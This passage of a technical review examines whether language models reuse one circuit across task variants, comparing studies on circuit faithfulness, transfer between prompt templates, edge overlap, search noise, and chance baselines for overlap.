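Their test was harsher than the ones used to find the circuits because they paired every prompt with every counterfactual, so a patch could bring in a different place and object as well as a different name. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the counterfactual was the same function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" although the original prompt didn't contain it. Some of the divergence therefore comes from the choice of counterfactual. They also didn't look for a separate circuit on the romantic prompts. The IOI circuit clearly leaves something out there, but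 a single larger circuit might still cover all the prompts.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues, who built the 32 prompt variants described earlier, tested how much an average can hide by looking for a single circuit in a mix of prompts from two unrelated tasks. For each pair of tasks, they ran EAP-IG separately on 600 prompts from the first task, 600 from the second, and a mix of 300 from each. Every circuit kept the top 5% of the model's connections. The table gives the circuits' faithfulness on held-out prompts for addition and entity binding (finding the object in a named box) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

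| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. The mixed circuit matches the addition circuit on addition and beats the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's two scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

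The mixed circuit is mostly a union of parts of the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains about 43% of the addition circuit's connections, yet it does as well at addition. More than half of the addition circuit therefore seems unnecessary, and a budget of 5%, about 50,000 connections in this model, is easily large enough to include a second mechanism.

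A circuit found on an unbalanced mixture of two tasks can still score well on the less common one. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which a list of names repeats and the model must supply the next one. The circuit found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI. When 30% of the prompts were IOI, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it matched that circuit. So if a third of the prompts in an ordinary dataset used a second mechanism, the usual procedure could return one circuit that scores well on all of them.

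Across ten combinations of model and task pair, no half-and-half circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. Patching every connection directly, which was computationally feasible only in GPT-2 small, gave the same pattern. With the cruder EAP estimate, two of nine pairs did not fit this pattern. For instance, the half-and-half circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Circuit discovery can therefore merge two mechanisms without any sign in the scores, though it doesn't always do so.

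This weakens an argument for reuse that relies on one circuit scoring well over many templates. It doesn't show that any real task has more than one mechanism, because the researchers added the second mechanism themselves.

### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai and colleagues looked for different mechanisms within a task by finding a circuit on each variant and testing it on the others. They compared only pairs of variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of people or the order of the names, and only in models that do the task reasonably well. This left 136 pairs across four tasks and three models.

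Some variants are harder to explain than others, so a circuit's score on its own prompts is a poor standard for its score elsewhere. They therefore compared it with the circuit found on the target variant:

shortfall(i → j) = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

Even a circuit that explains both variants equally well will show some shortfall by chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, they drew two random samples with replacement from a variant's test set and measured the difference in the same circuit's faithfulness between them, repeating this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference exceeded in only 5% of repetitions. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than both variants' noise floors. The median floor was 0.056. At that floor, if the target's own circuit scored 0.90, another circuit would fail below about 0.84.

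| Number of pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. However, entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs because it has many variants, which differ in list length and in which item the prompt asks about. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways. The two one-way results for the addition task are also marginal, with shortfalls of at most about 0.03.

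The most striking drop comes from entity binding with eight boxes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On prompts that ask about the last object, the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.93, while the circuit found on prompts about the first object scores 0.27, a gap of 0.66. The wording of the two prompts differs by only one letter. Rai and colleagues' text describes one circuit falling from 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27, but their full results put the first-object circuit at 0.80 on its own prompts. This discrepancy doesn't affect the 0.66 gap.

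Circuits for neighbouring positions look much more alike. In the same model, their edge overlap is 0.60 to 0.76, and it falls steadily as the positions get farther apart, to 0.41 for the first and last.

The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit works on the other. The table below gives each score, followed by the score of the target variant's own circuit.

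| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B (own) | B's circuit on A (own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names, with letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI with names, with letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI with names, with letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI with three people, with filler sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
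| Llama-3.1-8B | First object, eighth object | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Third object, eighth object | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fourth object, eighth object | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |

The most convincing case is replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y", which causes a failure in every model. Some of the others are weaker. For example, the eighth-object circuit in Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.96 on third-object prompts and fails because the third-object circuit scores 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour. Even in these seven pairs, the circuit usually still reproduces a good part of the behaviour. The lowest score is 0.39, whereas circuits for unrelated tasks often score near zero on each other's prompts.

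The noise floor also leaves out chance variation in the prompts used to find the circuit, which the next section covers. It accounts only for variation in the test prompts. Circuits found from two separate halves of the same variant overlap by just 0.58. The median overlap is 0.54 for pairs of variants that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way, and 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways. Overlap hardly distinguishes one-way from two-way transfer, and most of the difference between two variants' circuits also appears between circuits from two samples of one variant.

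### What a one-way transfer can mean

This group contains 86 of the 136 pairs, so how one interprets it matters a good deal. Rai and colleagues suggest that the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or that the two may be distinct but partly overlap.

In IOI, the circuit for one name order, BABA, seems to contain what the model needs for the other, ABBA ("When Mary and John…, John gave"), and something more. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ABBA prompts scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scores 0.85. The BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. Direct patching finds better circuits with a similar pattern. Its ABBA circuit scores 0.87 on ABBA prompts but 0.54 on BABA prompts, while its BABA circuit scores above 0.9 on both. In the two larger models, the ABBA circuit loses much less when the name order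 changes, 0.14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Partial overlap is harder to demonstrate. Two mechanisms might share enough connections for one circuit to produce the right answers on the other's prompts, perhaps by a different route from the model's. The scoring rule can't exclude this, because it penalizes only scores that are too low. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit found on lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the native circuit scores 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, even though the circuit's preference for the right answer is about twice as strong as the model's.

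The full results also suggest a simpler explanation, that one of the two circuits may just be poor. EAP-IG's circuit for passive IOI prompts in GPT-2 small scores only 0.52 on passive prompts, while the BABA circuit scores 0.85 on them. The passive circuit also falls short on BABA prompts, at 0.72 against 0.85, so the pair counts as one-way. Rai and colleagues then patched each connection directly instead of estimating its effect. The passive circuit now scored 1.02 on its own prompts and 0.98 on BABA prompts, and the BABA circuit scored 0.97 on passive ones, so the apparent difference between active and passive came from the estimate. It's unclear how many of the other one-way results have the same cause, since direct patching took too much compute for the larger models.

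### Circuits found on single prompts

A transfer test compares groups of prompts that researchers chose in advance. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* instead finds a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and checks which circuits resemble each other. If the model used one circuit for the task, circuits for prompts from different templates would overlap as much as circuits for prompts from the same template.

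The study scores connections with CEAP, a variant of EAP-IG. CEAP multiplies the change in a sender's output at each step by the slope at that step and adds up the results, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average slope. In the earlier example with slopes of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, EAP-IG returned −1.0 for a total change of −2. Suppose the output changes by −1.6 in the first step and by −0.1 in each of the other four. CEAP then returns −1.6, because most of the change happened where the slope was steep.

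The clearest result is for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model must continue phrases like "The book from the shelves" with a verb in the right number. The prompts come from fifteen sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. Their circuits fall into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them.

Near-zero overlap is much stronger evidence of a difference than the values of 0.3 to 0.5 in the transfer test. But the thirty templates fall into only two groups, so the result doesn't show that each template has its own circuit. The study doesn't say which templates are in each group, but its full list of templates suggests a possible explanation. In six of the fifteen patterns, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", so its grammatical number is already available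 where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, other words follow the noun, and attention heads must move its number to that position. If the two groups follow this division, the model uses two circuits because only one group requires this step.

One example in the study compares a prompt of each type. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" have an edge overlap of only 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gives the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. Using the first prompt's circuit instead changes this difference to −0.22. The study concludes that the transferred circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. However, everything outside that circuit carries activations from the counterfactual "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A circuit that contributed nothing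 could therefore also produce a negative score, so the example shows that the circuit fails to transfer, but not that it pushes the model in the wrong direction.

The study's results for its other two tasks, IOI and completing a range of years, need more caution. In the IOI test on GPT-2 small, even circuits with about 20% of all connections fell short of the study's faithfulness target, so their overlap is harder to interpret. In the year task, the study's "templates" are prompts with the same wording but a different tens digit in the starting year. For digits 1 to 9, the circuits change gradually, with no clear clusters. It's more natural to say that some connections matter more for some numbers than to say that the model has several mechanisms, which would imply that the mechanism shifts a little with every digit.

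### Sparse training

Models may spread a task over several circuits because they have more weights than they need. If so, training them with fewer weights might force the circuits to merge. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tests this on small code models that Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights set to zero. Earlier work had found that such training shrinks the circuit for a task. The two tasks are closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". The table gives the average overlap between circuits for prompts from different templates when each circuit contains about 5% of connections.

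| Non-zero weights | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 million | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Dense model, for comparison | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Overlap rises as the number of weights falls. But compared with the model closest to it in test loss, which has 3.7 million weights, the dense model has as much overlap on one task and more on the other. Overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rises with sparsity, by a comparable amount. A model with few weights may have to reuse connections for many purposes, without developing a more general method for either task. Models that also limit the number of non-zero activations mostly have even lower overlap, between 0.21 and 0.26 on quotation marks.

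The study concludes that sparsity doesn't solve the problem, though by its measurements the problem is milder in these models than in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. Random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.03, so circuits for different templates overlap far more than they would by chance.

### The argument from unlimited templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes from its results that circuit research may never find a complete circuit for a task, because different templates activate different circuits and researchers can test only some of the unlimited templates that could express the task. It follows that researchers who edit a known circuit to change a model's behaviour can't be sure what will happen on untested templates.

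An unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits, because many templates can share one. In the study's main example, thirty templates fall into two broad groups. If a hundred more fell into the same two groups, a researcher could describe both circuits and have good reason to think the account nearly complete. The pessimism would be justified if every tenth template brought a new circuit. Deciding between these cases would require adding more templates and recording how often the existing circuits fail on a new one. The study doesn't include this test, and according to the study, there is no principled way yet to tell which templates engage the same circuit.

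The mixed-dataset experiment also weakens the argument. One circuit can be faithful to two unrelated tasks at once, so one circuit could cover many templates even if each template uses a different mechanism. Such a circuit might be too large and mixed to explain much.

The warning about editing is better supported. An edit that works on tested templates may not work on new ones, and the low scores on some variants show that this risk is real. The warning would apply even if most tasks had one circuit, because researchers would still have to identify the exceptions. The study suggests using the similarity between circuits for known templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an edit.

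It also argues that separate circuits are a sign of limited intelligence. A person can solve all the prompts of a task with one algorithm, so a model that uses several is storing redundant programs that a more intelligent model would compress into one. But this assumes that two circuits with different connections run different algorithms, and low overlap alone doesn't show that.

### How far a circuit reaches

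Defenders of reuse can point out that in 129 of the 136 pairs (95%), a circuit transfers in at least one direction. Counted by direction, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeed. So for many pairs, some circuit works on both variants, and the researcher has to choose the right prompts to find it.

In entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the circuits for the first and eighth objects fail on each other's prompts, and this pair is one of the seven that give the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Yet the circuit found on prompts about the seventh object scores between 0.95 and 1.17 on all eight positions, at least as high as each position's own circuit. This doesn't prove that the model has one mechanism, since a single circuit can contain two. But this circuit was found using only prompts about the seventh object, so if it contains two mechanisms, the model must be using both on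 those prompts, and it's then misleading to say that each position has its own.

Another reply is that "task" is a human label. People group prompts by how they themselves would solve them, but training a model to predict text doesn't require it to divide its computation the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Rai and colleagues also want each circuit's scope to follow the model's mechanisms, and they sort prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits.

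This definition makes "one circuit per task" true by stipulation, so the disagreement becomes about how large the sets of prompts are. The sets may also lack clear boundaries. Overlap between entity-binding circuits falls gradually from one position to the next, so where a researcher draws the line between "the same circuit" and "a different one" depends on how much loss of faithfulness they will accept.

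## The view that different circuits can carry out one mechanism

Circuits found on template prompts and on varied prompts can share few connections even though the model does the same thing on both. In a transformer, the same information often reaches the output by several routes. Suppose attention heads A and B both copy the right name, and either one is enough. A search for a small circuit will keep one and drop the other, and a slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. Searches on the two sets of prompts can then return different circuits, although the model used both heads every time.

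If this is common, low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms until someone also tests whether the circuits behave differently.

### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the task and prompt layout fixed and changed only how common the words are. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model must continue with the target, so it has to find the earlier occurrence of the five words and copy the word that followed. In the counterfactual prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so nothing indicates what to copy.

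The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data and matched the bands for word length. A control condition drew on all four bands, giving more weight to common words. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they generated three datasets per condition and found a circuit on each, for a total of 75. Their search method, ACDC, patches connections one at a time and removes those that barely change the model's output probabilities when patched.

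The first two numeric columns below give the average edge overlap between circuits from the same band and from different bands. The last two come from a functional test in which Bayat Makou and colleagues started with only the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in just one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain, own condition | Gain, other conditions |
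|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The circuits are slightly specialised in structure. In every model, circuits from different bands overlap less than those from the same band, by a small but statistically reliable margin. However, condition-specific connections help other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own, which suggests that the connections found only for rare words do not do something special for rare words. Adding the same number of random connections raises accuracy by only one to three points.

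These connections are also unstable, with only 1–2% appearing in all three circuits for their condition. The connections common to all five conditions aren't enough by themselves to match the full circuit's accuracy, and in the 1.4B model they retain just 14% of it. But adding the connections that at least three conditions share closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M.

Whole circuits transfer less evenly. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92.1% accuracy on prompts from the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reach only 71.7% on prompts from the rarer ones. In the three models between 160M and 1B, the difference is 5 to 9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of what the smaller ones need. If they are right, a single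 mechanism can produce one-way transfer just because one circuit is less complete than the other. One-way transfer was the most common result among the 136 pairs of prompt variants in the previous section.

They also ran a test that doesn't depend on any circuit. They took the residual stream vector at the last position of one prompt and inserted it at the same layer in a run on another. If the model then gives the first prompt's target, the vector has the same meaning in both runs. At the best layer, this succeeded at least 94% of the time in models above 70M parameters. Using two different bands instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.4 points.

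That layer usually comes late in the model, though, when the vector at the last position probably already contains the answer. The test is therefore better evidence that the model represents its answer the same way for rare and common words than that it computes the answer the same way. One remaining difference is that the models settle on their final answer later for rare words, at 78–90% of their depth, than for common ones, at 61–72%.

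### Which connections the test leaves intact

Researchers test a circuit by patching everything outside it, but they differ on what counts as outside. Edge-level evaluation leaves only the chosen connections intact. Source-level evaluation also leaves intact every other connection that starts from a component with at least one chosen connection. Suppose head A feeds into B, C and D, and the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. Edge-level evaluation patches A's connections to C and D, while source-level evaluation leaves all three intact.

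Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to a deliberately incomplete circuit, containing only the connections common to all five conditions. Accuracy was between 12% and 62% at edge level and between 51% and 99% at source level. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. But the full circuits in the 1.4B model already average 88% at edge level, so a more lenient test could add at most 12 points. Still, a source-level test can make two circuits look equally good because of connections that neither search selected.

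The choice between replacing heads and replacing connections matters for the IOI circuit too. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by replacing the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit, which kept some connections between the circuit's heads that their diagram omits. Replacing every connection outside the diagram raises the average to nearly 150% of the model's logit difference. The circuit as drawn is therefore less faithful to the model than the one they tested, although it favours the right name more strongly.

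The result also depends on how one averages. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5 and the circuit's are 3 and 3, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the two individual ratios, 300% and 60%, gives 180%. On real IOI prompts, the individual ratios vary enormously, and some exceed 10,000%.

Extreme faithfulness scores do not necessarily mean that the model used another mechanism on those prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that the worst scores tend to occur where the model has only a weak preference, so the formula divides by a small number. With no baseline to subtract, a model preference of 0.1 and a circuit preference of 0.5 give a faithfulness of 5, though they differ by only 0.4. If the model's preference were 4.0, the same difference would give 1.1.

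### A task with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no separate mechanisms is informative only if it would have detected them had they existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms to check this. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that open with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model must find the earlier occurrence of the final token and copy the token that followed it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give the final token's partner from a fixed table memorised during training.

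Seven models learned both rules. In six, switching off the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall of the memorised table, while switching off the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. This showed, without a circuit search, that the two rules relied on different components.

The researchers then ran the usual search and transfer tests on the six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly to new data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and one rule's circuit reached only 58% accuracy on the other rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

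The method can therefore detect a complete split between two mechanisms in a small model. This case is easy because one rule depends on the earlier context and the other depends only on the final token. The control doesn't show whether the method would distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their parts, as the mechanisms for two wordings of one task might.

The transfer test also had limited statistical power. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains in the table do show an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that this advantage comes from patching with counterfactual activations. It almost disappears when they use zeros instead, and it's no longer significant when they use averages.

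Neither check is conclusive, so a small degree of specialisation remains possible. With zeros, accuracy in the three largest models falls so low that there is little left to compare. With averages, the estimated advantage in those models is larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too uncertain to count as significant.

The main result held on a second task, subject-verb agreement, in prompts where a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. In the three bands that could be matched for word length, band-specific connections helped other bands 94–99% as much as their own. Their advantage on their own band was statistically significant only in the 410M model, where it was 1.9 points. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy.

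The size pattern did not recur, as circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. In four of the five models, transfer was better from common words to rare ones than in the other direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the swaps of internal states or the source-level tests on this task.

### Noise in the search

Some of the difference between two circuits comes from the search itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) traced this noise from single prompts to finished circuits. They patched every connection in GPT-2 small directly, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was roughly half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

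They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average edge overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56 when they resampled prompts from one dataset with replacement, 0.79 when they generated new datasets, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, which supports the view that low overlap between templates can be noise. The comparison is slightly uneven because they had no paraphrases for one of the three tasks, subject-verb agreement.

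Many of these circuits were also very small and inaccurate. In a comparison of seven EAP settings, the IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Two circuits of seven connections that differ in just one have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. They also note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because more data or better estimates might reduce it.

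CEAP, the scoring method introduced in the previous section, aims at better estimates. Let x(k) be the input after k of m equal steps from the counterfactual prompt to the original, and z(k) the sender's output there. Then

effect ≈ Σ (z(k) − z(k+1)) · ∇(v) M(x(k)), for k = 0 to m − 1

EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average slope, so it can rank connections in the wrong order, as in this invented two-step example.

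| | Change × slope, step 1 | Change × slope, step 2 | CEAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A | 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connection B | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.1 × 2.0 | 0.38 | 1.10 |

If each slope holds throughout its step and the two contributions add without interacting, patching A changes the output by 1.0 and patching B changes it by 0.38, yet EAP-IG ranks B first. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proves that in such additive cases conductance, the exact quantity behind CEAP, always ranks connections by the size of their patching effect, while the exact quantity behind EAP-IG does not always do so. Contributions in a real model also interact, so this property is a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee the right order everywhere.

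To measure CEAP's benefit over EAP-IG, the study drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on them, separately for each template. The models were GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. But the study's evidence that circuits group by template also comes from CEAP, so the noise that CEAP removes can't explain those groups.

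Another remedy is to search several times and keep the connections that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on fresh data and keeping only the connections that most of the searches find. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead varies the analyst's settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. It has been tested only on models of one to two billion parameters and short factual prompts.

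Rai and colleagues' noise floor left out search noise, but the copying task gives some idea of how much search noise affects transfer. In that task, circuits from different datasets of the same band shared as few as 21% of their connections across all three searches, but were 99% to 102% as accurate on each other's test prompts as on their own. Large random differences in structure therefore had almost no effect on transfer. If EAP-IG circuits behave similarly, search noise could explain a marginal failure to transfer but not a large one.

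### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap figure needs a floor, the value that two unrelated circuits of the same size would reach. If each circuit is a random share p of a model's N connections, they have on average p²N connections in common and 2pN − p²N in either. The expected Jaccard index is therefore approximately

J = p / (2 − p)

This gives 0.05 / 1.95, or 0.026, for circuits with 5% of connections, and 0.18 for circuits with 30%. The table uses this formula for several reported comparisons. For the copying and memorisation circuits, it uses the floor that Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated from the circuits' sizes.

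| Comparison | Circuit size | Chance | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one variant's prompts (Rai and colleagues) | 5% | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| Different frequency bands, Pythia-70M | 31% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Different frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.014 | 0.37 |
| Copying rule and memorised table | varies | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Overlap between frequency bands seems to fall by half from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. But it rises from about 4 times the level expected by chance to about 26 times, because the larger model's circuits contain a much smaller share of its connections. The copying and memorisation circuits come closest to the chance level, as one would expect of different mechanisms.

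Overlap also has a practical ceiling, the overlap between circuits found on two samples of the same prompts. For Rai and colleagues' circuits, this ceiling is the 0.58 in the table rather than 1.

The formula assumes that every connection is equally likely to enter a circuit, but real searches select some much more often than others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides an extreme case. Its circuits consist of whole components instead of connections, and in the Gemma 2 models more than 90% of the components that EAP-IG selects are MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP layers, so a circuit with 10% of the components contains 23. If two circuits each consisted of 23 MLP layers picked at random from the 26, their overlap would be about 0.79, whereas the formula gives 0.05.

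This helps to explain an odd result in the same study. On average, circuits for two different tasks overlap more (0.56) than circuits that two search methods find for the same task (0.23). The study also disabled circuits to test how specific they were to their tasks. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit.

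The results reverse when the units are individual MLP neurons. Disabling a task's own circuit does 29 points more damage than disabling another task's. But in a typical single-prompt circuit, only 4% of the neurons appear in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts, compared with 89% of whole components. The same model can therefore seem to reuse nearly everything or nearly nothing across prompts, depending on the size of the units.

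### Single prompts and whole datasets

A circuit for a single prompt is much noisier than one averaged over a dataset. Suppose a connection's score is normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the connection enters the circuit when its score is above 0.8. It would then enter 58% of single-prompt circuits. Given two such circuits, it would enter both 34% of the time and at least one 82% of the time. If all the relevant connections were like this one, the expected overlap between the two circuits would be about 0.34 / 0.82, or 0.41.

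When the scores are averaged over 400 prompts, the standard deviation of the average is 1.0 / √400, or 0.05, so the connection is four standard deviations above the cutoff and enters the circuit practically every time. The overlap between circuits from two such datasets would be close to 1, though the model hasn't changed. Connections with averages very near the cutoff still enter some circuits and not others, so even large datasets don't give identical circuits.

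High circuit overlap between datasets shows only that the average is reproducible. An average can combine several mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits did. When circuits for single prompts overlap little, the cause may be noise or different mechanisms.

Comparing circuits within and across templates helps to separate these two causes. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement overlap substantially within each of the two template groups, so single-prompt noise alone can't explain the near-zero overlap between the groups.

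### Circuits built to differ

The studies so far compared circuits found on different prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts the same and searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They trained a set of on-off switches, one per connection, so that the circuit gives the right answer while everything outside it is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

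For IOI in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each with perfect accuracy. The circuits share only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, even with a penalty on shared connections, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Their graph counts a head's query, key and value inputs separately and so has about 32,500 connections. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of them, an overlap of 1.9%.

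Over 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Random circuits of this size would almost never share even one connection across 20 searches, though Chen and colleagues treat 11 as negligible. Those 11 connections alone give more than 90% accuracy.

Within this core, three connections reach 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads. With no input to its query or key, it can't attend selectively, so it probably attends to every position about equally. It then lowers the repeated name's logit more than the other's, because that name occurs twice, and the correct name ends up with the higher logit. If this reading is correct, the small circuit solves the task by counting names, which is not how the full IOI circuit works, so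 a circuit can give the right answers by a mechanism that the model doesn't normally rely on.

Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. They ran a different search method, Edge Pruning, with two different goals. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06 when the search only had to favour the right answer, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's full output distribution. Much of the variety seems to come from requiring only right answers, which allows the search to find solutions that differ from the model's.

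Chen and colleagues also banned the three connections and searched again. On IOI prompts with both name orders, they could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. On ABBA or BABA prompts alone, they still found small circuits that worked well. They conclude that no connection is indispensable. But with a single name order, the answer is always the first name, or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated. The new circuits may therefore solve an easier task. Ruling out this shortcut would require testing the ABBA circuit on BABA prompts.

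*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) denies that different circuits are versions of one mechanism. It varies the analyst's choices, such as patching method, size threshold and prompt wording. The resulting circuits are more alike in structure than random circuits of the same size, but their agreement in function is barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

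Bayat Makou and colleagues seem to find the opposite, but their result is also compatible with a kappa near zero. Pairs of their circuits are both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, and two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would do so on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Neither result settles whether the circuits share a mechanism, and *Explanation Multiplicity* covers only one model and one task.

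### From word frequency to templates

The copying study varied word frequency but kept the template fixed. Every prompt has the same 21 positions, with the same roles and the same rule for finding the answer. The result is a good reason not to infer separate mechanisms from low overlap between two templates' circuits, but it doesn't show that the templates share a mechanism. When a circuit clearly fails on another template, as the IOI circuits did when letters replaced names, that failure is evidence of a difference that doesn't depend on overlap.

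Bayat Makou and colleagues made one change that resembles a change of template. In the prompts for Pythia-160M, they removed the ten words between the target and the repeated sequence. The circuits for the long and short prompts have an overlap of 0.54, and the table gives their accuracy.

| Circuit found on | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Long prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

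They summarise this as 97% transfer, which is the circuits' average accuracy on prompts of the other length divided by their average accuracy on prompts of their own length. But the transfer is uneven. The circuit from the long prompts is more accurate on short prompts than the short prompts' own circuit, while the circuit from the short prompts does 12 points worse on the long ones. The two lengths may well share a mechanism, but only the circuit from the long prompts captures it well enough to work on both.

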